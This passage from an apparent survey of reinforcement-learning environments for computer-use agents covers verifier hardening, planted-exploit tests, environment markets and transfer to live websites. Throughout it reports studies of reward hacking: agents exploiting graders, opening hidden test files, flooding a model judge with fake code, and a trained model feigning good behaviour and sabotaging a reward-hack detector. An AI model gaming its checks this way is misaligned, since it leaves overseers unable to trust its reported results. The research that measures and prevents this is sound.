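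The researchers then had a coding agent patch the flaws and ran BenchJack again. After one round of patches, BenchJack could still exploit 29 tasks in OSWorld and 52 in WebArena. The 29 OSWorld tasks were designed to be impossible, and an agent earned credit for saying so, but the grader had no way to check whether the agent had investigated first. The 52 WebArena tasks had short expected answers, which the grader accepted anywhere in the reply. Within three rounds, BenchJack could no longer exploit any task in either benchmark.

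Other benchmarks were harder to fix. BenchJack still exploited all 17 tasks in FrontierSWE, a set of long programming tasks, after the patches. Wang, Li and colleagues found that patches tended to hold when the grader's evidence came from a process or machine outside the agent's control. The agent could usually undo or bypass a patch when it shared a machine with the grader.

The results for WebArena and OSWorld have two limitations. First, zero exploitable tasks means only that one particular search found no more exploits. Second, a patch can block cheating by making a task impossible to pass honestly, and the attack rate doesn't measure this. For example, one OSWorld patch blocks an exploit by giving a score of 0 on any task whose expected answer comes from the machine the agent controls, so no agent can pass those tasks.

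The researchers also turned their classes of flaws into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. One of the simplest is whether an agent that returns empty responses scores above zero on any task. A trainer can answer it for every environment in a collection without reading code.

### From an exploit to a learned habit

An agent may not learn every exploit that a determined attacker can build. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show leading models using these attacks in normal runs, and that some of the attacks might be hard for a model to construct. BenchJack reads the grader's code before it attacks, whereas an agent in training usually sees only the software.

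Reinforcement learning can reinforce an exploit only after a rollout has found it. If one rollout in 100,000 does so by chance, a run of 6,400 rollouts, like the one on Echoverse, would have about a 6% chance of finding it. A run of two million, about what CUA-Gym's settings imply, would find it about 20 times. A flaw that is harmless in a small experiment could therefore be serious in a large one. The chance also depends on the agent, since a more capable one may look for shortcuts deliberately. Reports from working training programmes are better evidence of which exploits agents discover.

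### Hardening verifiers with weaker models

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trainers can use the models they already have to fix verifiers before a stronger agent finds the flaws. Three leading models were first asked to find shortcuts in 1,860 terminal and programming tasks without seeing the verifiers' code, and they succeeded on 409 (22%). BenchJack's attacks, which were designed with access to the code, succeeded much more often, which suggests that seeing the code helps an attacker considerably.

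The repair procedure first moves the verifier to a separate machine and copies over only the files the agent was supposed to produce. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna in the main experiment, then attacks the verifier. To make up for its weakness, it can read the verifier's code. When an attack works, a second agent proposes a repair. The system accepts the repair only if a reviewer agrees that the task hasn't changed, known correct solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can still solve the task from the instruction alone. The attacker then starts again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

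The fresh attempt catches faults that the stored solutions miss. In one case, a repair passed all 11 stored solutions but stopped copying a file that a new, legitimate solution needed. The fresh attempt failed, so the repair agent restored the file.

Zeng and colleagues then let stronger models attack the results. This table gives the success rates of Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work:

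| State of the environments | Honest attempts | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Verifier on a separate machine | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After the full procedure | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| After repairs without the acceptance checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Separation alone stopped more than half of the attacks by a model that couldn't see the code, but very few by a model that could. Repeated repair helped against both models. A trainer who measured only attacks would have chosen the verifiers built without the acceptance checks, which were the hardest to attack but rejected a lot of honest work.

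Later rounds also helped less. The success rate of attacks with the verifier's code fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, and then only to 63.1% over the other thirteen. The procedure stops when the weaker model finds no further exploit or uses up its rounds, yet Opus 5 still succeeded in nearly two-thirds of its attacks on the finished versions. A clean audit therefore rules out only the flaws that the auditor could find with the effort it spent, and a stronger agent may find others.

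None of these tasks involves a screen. In a mock web application, an agent that works only through the browser normally can't reach the verifier or its files, so the two are already largely separated. Desktop environments are closer to the cases Zeng and colleagues studied, because the verifier often reads files from the machine the agent has been using. Copying only the expected files to a clean machine before grading should help there too.

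### Planting exploits to measure cheating

Researchers can measure how often agents take a shortcut by leaving one in the environment and recording which agents use it, so no person or model has to guess at an agent's intentions from a long record of its actions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents this way in text games such as Wordle and Battleship. Each agent received a small file system along with the game. Depending on the game, the files contained the hidden answer, source code with a planted bug, or the opponent's instructions, and a program recorded any use of them.

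Across twelve models, agents took a planted shortcut in an average of 17% of trials of three games each. The rate varied widely by shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the hidden answer in 1.8% of trials but used the planted bug in 36%. Most models cheated more when the games were harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. In a separate test where agents remembered earlier games, agents that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

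The effect of difficulty is worrying for training on long tasks. False positives already do the most damage on tasks where agents rarely succeed honestly, and they would do more if agents also took more shortcuts on those tasks.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to 89 realistic terminal tasks and newer models. Each environment contained a folder with the reference solution and the tests, and monitoring software recorded any access to them. Without any warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks. A general instruction to avoid unintended shortcuts lowered this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files lowered it to zero. The general instruction raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 47.7% to 59.8%, and the model still opened the files in 16.3% of tasks when told not to.

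The general warning is the most realistic condition, since a trainer who knew about a particular flaw would fix it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni describe their rates as a lower bound on reward hacking, because the agents may have used other exploits that nobody planted. But the monitoring counts every access as cheating, including some doubtful cases. The note in the folder describes the files without forbidding anyone to read them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them.

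A model's rate on one such test also doesn't reliably predict its rate on another. Of the four models that Roth, Bercovich and Efroni compared, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by ignoring its instructions, because the tests contradict them. Rates from terminal tasks therefore can't replace measurements on computer-use agents.

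A trainer with a mock application could take those measurements directly. The trainer could plant a seemingly leftover staff page on the lodging site that marks any booking as paid, and log every visit to it. If visits became more common during training, the trainer would know that the agent was learning to look for shortcuts, and could search the other environments for unintended ones. The planted page should earn no reward, because a reward would teach the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

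## Reports from working training programmes

The companies that train the leading computer-use agents publish little about their environments and almost nothing from their training logs. Outsiders have to rely on interviews, company posts, business news and a few papers that describe what went wrong in a training run. In early 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter published the results of Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people at environment startups, newer AI laboratories and leading developers. They interviewed nine people in calls and nine by text or email.

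### What buyers want and what they get

Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. Their examples come from programming, where a model may look up the solution or open a later version of the code that already contains the fix. One founder said that making a grader resist such tricks takes many rounds of checking. Interviewees were still concerned even though, according to Barber and Denain, models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

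The sharpest complaint was about imitation websites. One laboratory researcher saw good reasons to use them, but said that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that builders let an AI write the site and barely check it. Repeated testing and repair made AI-written applications usable in the construction projects, but this work takes time and money, which a seller may prefer to save.

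Buyers also care how often a model can solve a task. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task the model never solves may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the tasks at 0% can become learnable as the model improves. A trainer might retire a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The 2% minimum suits only trainers who can run large groups of rollouts, because at that rate most groups of eight would contain no success.

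Sellers find it hard to produce more tasks without lowering quality. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was not, and a researcher worried about contractors who have a language model do the work. CUA-Gym's tasks also come from language models, but its system runs and tests every script, which a contractor who pastes in a model's answer may not do.

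Interviewees expected strong growth in *enterprise workflows*, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. Only part of this work is computer use, because an agent can operate some business software by calling its functions directly. Other products can only be used through the screen.

### Prices and spending

SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 companies that sell environments and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites to develop its ChatGPT agent. The report and the interviews together give a rough price list.

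| Purchase | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| High-quality imitation of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 | Several interviewees |
| Contract with one customer | Often six or seven figures per quarter | Several interviewees |

Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as non-exclusive rights. The 32,112 tasks in CUA-Gym would have cost $6 million to $64 million at $200 to $2,000 each, but Wang and colleagues paid about 43 cents per accepted task.

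Buyers may still have good reason to pay for people's work. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, which builds environments, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task in training. Suppose half of a seller's $200 tasks are broken and useless for training. Each working task then costs the buyer $5,200, including the price of a broken task and the computing wasted on it. If a rival's $2,000 tasks all work, each costs $4,400 with computing included. The cheap tasks lose their advantage unless the buyer can find the broken ones before training on them.

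Estimates of total spending differ widely. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use vendors, and projects that spending will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The larger figure was an amount under discussion and may have covered more than those vendors. Even $1 billion would be small next to the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

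Business news from late 2026 shows a growing market, though it reports revenues and funding rather than unit prices. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that Halluminate, with nine employees, was selling finance environments at an annual rate in the mid-eight figures, or around $50 million. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said that four of the top five American developers of closed models were paying customers. Scale AI, a large data supplier, wrote in February that environments were part of nearly half of its new data-training projects.

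Investors are also funding this work. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that the company raised $40 million in July, with money from Wing VC and insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that in October Plato raised $16 million to pay professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations, and that another firm, micro1, said it would spend $1 billion on company data for similar environments.

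Wu estimates that the complexity of Halluminate's environments has to double every six to eight months for them to remain useful for training the best models. In one of the company's benchmark tasks, an agent revises a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal keep changing. Agents left out required changes or relied on outdated instructions. Wu has a commercial interest in environments becoming obsolete quickly, but the estimate fits the move from OSWorld to the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

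### Amazon's recipe

The fullest public account from a large developer is Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL*. It asks five things of an environment:

- *Realism*: layouts and scripts behave enough like the open web for skills to carry over.
- *Explorability*: the agent can leave the expected path and still get a sensible response.
- *Varied data*: there are enough records and layouts to support many different tasks.
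- *Correct verifiers*: the reward matches what the agent achieved.
- *Stable infrastructure*: timeouts and faulty resets are rare.

An environment can be explorable and still leave out parts of the original application, which is consistent with the finding that sparse imitations can be better for training than fuller ones. Amazon AGI Lab's example of poor explorability is a fake button that doesn't respond. Leaving out a wish list only makes the application smaller, but including a wish-list button that does nothing teaches the agent something false about buttons.

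The lab also describes a problem that has nothing to do with the software on the screen. Large training systems use one program to generate rollouts and another to update the model. The two may round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same action, and the differences multiply over a long task. Suppose a rollout contains 15,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model writes, and the training program rates each one 0.01% more probable than the generating program did. It then rates the whole rollout about 4.5 times as probable. (If the errors went in random directions, they would mostly cancel.)

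Amazon AGI Lab recommends using the same numerical precision in both programs and correcting the remaining difference by *importance sampling*. The trainer multiplies a rollout's contribution to the update by

w = P_train(rollout) / P_generate(rollout),

where each P is the probability that one program assigns to the agent's choices in that rollout. This corrects the mismatch on average, but a few rollouts with very large weights can dominate an update. Capping w makes training steadier at the price of leaving some of the mismatch in place. The same correction applies to rollouts from an older version of the agent, such as some of those in CUA-Gym.

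Long failed rollouts can dominate a training update if the trainer counts every token equally. For example, a failed attempt of 300 steps contains ten times as much text as a successful one of 30. Amazon AGI Lab suggests giving each rollout a similar total weight, and awarding partial credit so that training doesn't suppress the good early steps of an attempt that went wrong later.

The lab tracks recent success rates and favours tasks that the agent currently solves about 30 to 70% of the time. In that range, more than nine in ten groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. The interviewees' much lower minimum is compatible with this because it applies to buying tasks, and a task that the agent solves 2% of the time when it is bought can enter the range later.

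Amazon AGI Lab reports that extra training on mathematics and coding problems, with no web tasks, often improved results on its internal web tests. When looking for customer reviews, a model without this training tended to scroll and give up, while a model with it was more likely to guess that they were under Marketing and then User Content.

### Telling a crash from a failure

In a large run, some environments will crash, and the trainer has to decide how to score the affected rollouts. Suppose that in the booking task four of eight rollouts succeed, two fail and two end when the site crashes. If the trainer scores the crashes as failures, the average reward is 0.5, and every action in the crashed rollouts gets an advantage of −0.5, even if the agent was doing everything right. If crashes happen mostly when the calendar opens, the agent learns to avoid the calendar. Leaving out the crashed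 rollouts raises the average to 0.67 and penalises only the two real failures.

But a crash can also be the agent's fault. An agent that freezes the site by opening a hundred tabs should be penalised. If crashes never counted as failures, an agent could avoid the penalty for failing by crashing the site first. Amazon AGI Lab raises the question of when to mark a rollout as invalid rather than failed, but doesn't publish its rule.

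Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, advises repairing the environment before blaming the model if environment faults spoil more than 5% of rollouts (*How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, guest post, June 2026). The software should stop with an error when something breaks, because losing one rollout does less harm than training on a corrupted one.

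The post describes faults that don't look like crashes. In one example, an imitation customer database under heavy load returns records that are several minutes old. A sales agent acts sensibly on them but gets no reward, so it learns to send generic emails and avoid the sales records. In another, the environment rewards a support agent for marking a ticket "resolved", so the agent learns to mark tickets without helping anyone. Incomplete resets also leave data from one rollout in the next, so the environment rewards or punishes the agent for something it didn't do.

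The fault in the stale-records example appears only when many rollouts run at once, so an agent that tries every control on a lightly loaded machine would miss it. Builders therefore have to repeat their tests at the load they expect in training.

Auriel W also argues in *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly* that obviously artificial data changes how models behave, and that models may put in little effort or look for shortcuts when they recognise that an environment is fake. This is a practitioner's observation. It would be easy to test by training copies of a model on the same tasks, some with realistic records and others with visibly templated ones.

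### The agent that overwhelmed its judge

The best-documented case of an agent learning to fool a verifier in this kind of work comes from Meta. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Agents use the apps by calling their functions, without seeing a screen.

The verifier compares the agent's *write actions*, those that change something or send a message, with a correct sequence prepared by a person. The agent must call each function the right number of times and follow any required order and timing. Details such as an email's ID must match exactly. For free text, a language model judges whether the agent's message means the same as the prepared one.

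Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the search tasks, the agent looks something up and reports the answer. Its final message is therefore its only write action, and nearly the whole reward depends on the model judge. The agent learned to fill this message with text that resembled increasingly complicated code.

Froger and colleagues give an example in which the user wants to know which contact appears in the most calendar events. The agent replies that it has looked at the calendar and found the most common contact, but in place of the name it inserts a long string of template commands of the form "if this attendee count is greater than that one". The commands never run and the message doesn't identify the contact, but the judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues say that such messages overwhelmed the judge.

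They fixed this by having the judge also assess a message's style, regardless of the task. In their later experiments, the agent no longer exploited the verifier this way.

They also tested the verifier. They started from correct sequences of actions, made changes that should or should not invalidate them, and checked whether the verifier's verdicts were right. Because this catches only mistakes that someone has thought of, they also labelled 450 real attempts by hand.

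| Verifier | Agreement with people | Accepted attempts that were correct | Correct attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Full verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures imply that the judge alone accepted about a third of the failed attempts, while the full verifier accepted roughly half a percent. The second rate is very good, but on tasks that an agent solves only 2% of the time, about a fifth of the rewarded attempts would still be failures.

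The 450 attempts came from various models that Froger and colleagues ran on the benchmark, none of them trained against this verifier. Such models are unlikely to answer a calendar question with pages of template code, so their attempts could easily have missed the original exploit. The later training is better evidence that the repair works, because the agent would have been rewarded for getting around the repair.

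If the verifier checks every write action, an agent that sends a duplicate payment fails, which closes the gap that Abrich found in AppWorld's verifiers. But the verifier also rejects an agent that enters a meeting at the wrong time and then corrects it, because the correction is an extra change. This penalises recovering from mistakes, although learning to do so is one of the main reasons to use reinforcement learning.

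Anthropic researchers Rosu and Wang (2026) report a similar problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, in which they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. At first, a judge scored each investigation separately, and the model learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Asking the judge to compare two investigations of the same target worked better. In both cases, the judge read text written by the agent it was grading.

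### When exploits spread

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments on how quickly a model picks up an exploit. The company, which sells training services, asked a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts that followed certain rules and secretly gave extra reward for an irrelevant word such as "silver".

The word spread fastest when the real task left little room to improve. When the model had to meet every rule at once, which it almost never managed, half of its texts contained "silver" after 38 updates. This took 47 updates when the task was so easy that the model always passed, and 58 or 77 when the model could improve gradually. If the same holds for computer-use agents, keeping success rates in a middle range would slow reward hacking as well as make groups more informative.

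Prime Intellect also concludes that no exploit is rare enough to ignore safely. In a separate test, the word "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of stories about a forest before training and in 47.7% after 100 updates. But with 128 texts per update, a word that rare appears about once every five updates at its initial rate, so the experiment provides little evidence about an exploit that occurs in one rollout in 100,000.

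### Effects beyond the environment

A model that learns to exploit one grader may also behave differently elsewhere. The most direct evidence comes from an Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025). The researchers taught a model about possible exploits through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it in production coding environments where those exploits worked.

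The model learned to use reward hacks, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and feign good behaviour. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

Three remedies worked: preventing the exploits, making the safety training more varied, or telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting. The last reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, even though the model kept exploiting the grader. This is probably because a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to see itself as breaking rules.

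Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, look for a subtler change, in which a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards. They made two copies each of versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented articles and papers in which graders reward a certain coding style and users prefer another, and the other copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. The *grader gap* is the difference between how often the two copies use a given style. If the copy trained to believe that graders reward the style uses it in 70% of programs, and the other copy uses it in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points.

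The gap tended to grow from early to late versions. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. In one test of honesty, a model promises not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one. As expected, the gap was also larger in a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to reward hack, averaging 86 points on one style, compared with 33 for the original model.

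The growth may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This suggests that the outcome depends on the model or its training, though it doesn't refute the o3 result.

If reward-seeking does grow, varied training might encourage it. *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis based on a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common, which could help researchers test such arguments.

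An example with 6,400 rollouts shows the reasoning behind the hypothesis. Spread evenly over five applications, they give the agent 1,280 chances to learn a trick that works in only one of them. Spread over 100 applications, they give it 64. A general habit could increase the reward in all 6,400 rollouts either way, whether that habit is checking a form before submitting it or working out what the grader checks. Variety favours both kinds of habit, so training on many applications makes it more important that their verifiers don't share a weakness.

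None of these studies trained an agent to operate software through a screen. Højmark and colleagues summarise findings from two system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, but their summary doesn't separate computer use from other training. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited, and that this could affect its behaviour.

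### How far to trust insiders

Many of Barber and Denain's interviewees sell environments, and they benefit if customers believe that good ones are difficult to make. Researchers who buy environments have the opposite interest, so the two groups' agreement that reward hacking is the top concern is more credible. But the interviewees are anonymous, and the article doesn't report how many held each view. Sellers also don't always know how customers use their environments. One founder found it hard to say whether customers used them for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for imitation.

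Amazon AGI Lab reports relative gains on private tests for one part of its recipe, the reasoning data, but gives no comparison runs for the other parts, so a reader can't tell whether the 30 to 70% band matters more than correcting the mismatch between programs, or whether either matters much. Plato likewise says that checking how an agent worked, as well as the result, stops it from gaming the test. But the Echoverse step reward, which also checks the agent's work along the way, gave the agent something new to game.

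People who train agents can show that a fault happens, as Froger and colleagues did by publishing the message that fooled their judge, but they have not shown how common such faults are in the training of commercial computer-use agents. A developer could measure this by having people review a random sample of rewarded rollouts from each environment and publishing the share that did not complete the task.

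## Field tests: from simulated software to live software

An agent that reliably books rooms on a simulated lodging site may still fail on a real one. The real site may require it to log in again halfway through a booking. A cookie notice may cover the search box, the calendar may no longer match the simulated one, and a search for "Harbour Loft" may return forty similar names. The site may also block the agent because its traffic comes from a data centre. If the agent confirms a booking for the wrong number of guests, the user has to pay for it.

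### Why a skill may not carry over

Mock applications often start with the user already logged in, and their sessions never expire. *From RL to IRL* (Mishra, 2026), a talk from Amazon AGI Lab, gives the example of an agent that can submit an expense claim in a sandbox but mishandles an expired session. A real account may also lack permission for a step the mock account always allowed.

Copies also leave out rules that aren't visible on the screen. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test built on business software, argues that self-hosted test sites make agents look better than they are because the sites have simpler logic and fewer constraints than real products. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) points out that learned simulators approximate processes such as payment instead of running them, so an agent may struggle on a live system that looks identical. For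 example, an agent that has only seen payments succeed has had no practice dealing with a declined card.

Controlled sites such as WebArena also lack the pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays found on live sites, as Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *WebForge*. *RealGUINoise* (2026) tested seven agents with disturbances in the interface and found that giving an agent a structured description of the page did not guarantee that it coped. The seven agents differed in too many ways to show which design works best. Users' data also varies from person to person. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) observes that robustness studies mostly make artificial or temporary changes to an interface, and rarely test the same task across different people's accumulated records.

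Before taking an irreversible action on a live site, an agent should sometimes stop and ask the user, even though it earns its reward in a mock application by pressing "Confirm". *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained Microsoft's browser agents to complete a purchase or submit a form if the user has authorised it and supplied the necessary details, and otherwise to pause and ask.

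### Three tests that researchers call transfer

Researchers measure transfer with tests of very different difficulty. The agent may face new tasks in the software it practised on, similar software in another sandbox, or live software.

An agent may do well on new tasks in the same software because it has learned where the buttons are. Testing in a different sandbox rules that out, but the sandbox may still resemble the training software, as WebArena resembles some of the applications that Wang and colleagues used for CUA-Gym. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) trained a small agent on generated websites and tested it on WebShop, MiniWoB++ and part of WebArena. The agent improved on all three, and most on WebShop and MiniWoB++, whose structure is closest to that of the training sites.

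A test can run in a real browser and still use sandboxed pages. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to fill in forms inside a simulator that predicts the next page. They then served the benchmark's pages in an ordinary Chromium browser, where training raised the agent's success rate from 25.6% to 44.4%. This is good evidence that the skill transfers from predicted pages to working ones, but the pages were still the researchers' own, with no logins, blocks or redesigns.

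The same experiment shows how much the choice of test affects the score. Before training, the agent completed 74.9% of tasks in the simulator according to a model judge, almost three times its success rate in the browser. The browser test was instead graded by a program, which also failed the agent for altering protected fields or pressing forbidden buttons. Either the change of software or the change of grader could account for much of the difference.

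### The Echoverse scorecard

Pandya and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter model by imitation on the twelve mock worlds, using no live sites, and then tested it on two live-web benchmarks. They ran each benchmark once from a data centre and once through Browserbase, a hosted browser service that avoids many of the blocks and rate limits that sites apply to data-centre traffic.

| Test | Browser | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
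|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echoverse's own tasks | Not applicable | 36.5% | 67.1% | 30.6 |
| WebVoyager | Hosted | 66.5% | 71.5% | 5.0 |
| WebVoyager | Data centre | 50.9% | 55.6% | 4.7 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Hosted | 40.5% | 43.4% | 2.9 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Data centre | 29.5% | 37.2% | 7.7 |

Changing the browser raised scores more than training the model did. The hosted browser raised the untrained model's score by 15.6 points on WebVoyager and 11.0 on Online-Mind2Web. Comparing the trained model in a hosted browser with the untrained one in a data centre would show a gain of 20.6 points on WebVoyager, but only about five of those points come from training. Scores from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare unless each laboratory reports how its browser reached the sites. Awadallah and colleagues, for example, use the hosted service first and then rerun any blocked tasks without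 it.

On Online-Mind2Web, training helped more when the models ran from a data centre, where blocking makes fewer tasks possible. If blocking stopped both models on the same tasks, training should have helped less there. The trained model may be better at finding a way around a blocked page. The difference may also be chance, because a gain of 2.9 points on this benchmark is about nine tasks out of 300.

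In the hosted browser, training removed 48% of the failures on Echoverse's own tasks, compared with 15% on WebVoyager and 5% on Online-Mind2Web. The untrained model had less room to improve on these two live benchmarks because it already did better on them than on Echoverse's tasks, but that doesn't explain the smaller gains, since training also removed a smaller share of the failures.

Pandya and colleagues attribute the small gains to coverage. Their worlds mostly train an agent to change data behind a login, while the live benchmarks mostly test whether it can find information on public sites. As evidence, they cite the improvement on GitHub after they added a code-hosting world to an earlier training mix. The addition also raised the WebVoyager score from 50.9% to 52.9% and the Online-Mind2Web score from 29.5% to 31.1%. The starting scores equal the untrained model's, so the earlier mix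 seems not to have improved performance on live sites.

Awadallah and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Echoverse, provide stronger support for the coverage explanation. They built replicas of four sites used in WebVoyager (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub). They then trained one model on a small amount of data from unrelated sites and another on the same data plus recordings from the replicas. On the live versions of the four sites, the first model scored 73.4% and the second scored 83.4%. The percentages fit a total of 150 tasks, so the gain is about 15 tasks. Scores rose on all four sites, by between 5 points on Allrecipes and 13.5 on Hugging Face. Some of the gain may come from the second model having more training data.

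Live benchmarks also cover only some of what an agent might do on a site, because they rarely let it finish anything irreversible. When the Fara-1.5 agents stop to ask the user a question during a test, the testing program sends an instruction to continue without taking an irreversible step. A gain on these benchmarks therefore can't show whether practice on a mock lodging site helps an agent complete a real booking, which is the purpose of that practice.

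### How reliable the live scores are

Testers can't see a live site's database, so a model usually judges success from screenshots and the agent's text. Yuan and colleagues cite BrowserArena, a study in which GPT-4o, now an old model, agreed with people's judgments of web agents' attempts only 68% of the time. They also report that an early version of the Browser Use agent scored about 90% on WebVoyager but 30% on Online-Mind2Web, which covered many more sites and used careful human grading.

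Newer judges agree with people more often, though the evidence comes mainly from desktop software. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues described earlier, the judge agreed with human graders on 95 of 120 attempts (79%), while the grading programs agreed with them on 113 (94%). In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a GPT-5.6-Terra judge agreed with human graders on 75 of 80 tasks that spanned several applications. It rejected five of the 20 tasks that the graders accepted, and accepted none of the 60 they rejected.

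Four of those five rejections were among the better agent's fifteen successes, and one was among the other agent's five. The gap between their success rates was therefore 29 percentage points by people's count but only 20 by the judge's. The judge still ranked the agents correctly, but the same kind of error could have reversed the order of two closer agents.

Even a judge that usually agrees with the grading scripts can be wrong about most of the rollouts it accepts. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning of Computer-Use Agents for Environment Adaptation*, compared their judge with OSWorld's grading scripts on 1,444 public rollouts. On the rollouts from OpenAI's o3, the judge agreed with the scripts 89.4% of the time, but only 42% of the rollouts it accepted had passed the script. These figures imply that o3 succeeded on about 9% of its tasks. When successes are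 that rare, a judge can reach high agreement just by rejecting nearly everything. On rollouts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 82% of those the same judge accepted had passed.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that a judge's error rates can depend on the attempts it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not hold for another. This matters for small gains like those on the live benchmarks. Suppose two agents both succeed on 40% of tasks, and the judge accepts all of those successes. If it also accepts 10% of the first agent's failures and 15% of the second's, their scores will be 46% and 49%. This false gain of three points is as large as Echoverse's gain on Online-Mind2Web in the hosted browser. The paper recommends having people check a random sample of each agent's attempts, and reporting a range of possible rankings when the evidence doesn't settle the order. It doesn't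 test this procedure with working judges.

Judges may perform worse still in everyday use. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on conversations with agents that handle customers' transactions, and the judge missed most of the faults the reviewers found. These agents don't operate a screen, but the faults reviewers look for often span several turns, as they do in long computer tasks.

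Another approach is to have the people who set the tasks judge the agents. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let users choose a cloud desktop, add their own files or open websites, and describe a task. Two anonymous agents then attempted the task on identical machines, and the user chose the better one. The researchers collected 2,201 usable votes on 12 agents.

The users' votes ranked the agents differently from OSWorld. CoAct-1, an agent that writes code as well as clicking, had scored 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, the best published result at the time. It came fifth in the voting, and users marked 41.8% of its attempts as correct. Claude Sonnet 4 came first, with 52.0% marked correct. Based on their ratings, users would be expected to prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to CoAct-1 about two times in three. All these agents are now old, so the difference between the two rankings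 matters more than which agent came first.

Users may have ranked the agents differently partly because they value different things. They preferred agents that asked one or two questions to those that asked none or many, and sometimes preferred an agent that failed but recovered sensibly from mistakes. CoAct-1 may also have been at a disadvantage because users saw only a replay of the screen, which didn't show the code it ran. The tasks mattered too. When the researchers split 1,000 tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, the agents ranked differently in the two groups.

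### The dispute over clones

In *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use*, Yue argues that clones of websites remove what makes the live web hard. Yue works at Browser Use, which sells browser tools for agents and so has a commercial interest in the live web. The company also has unusually good information about what people want agents to do there, because its users have submitted hundreds of millions of tasks.

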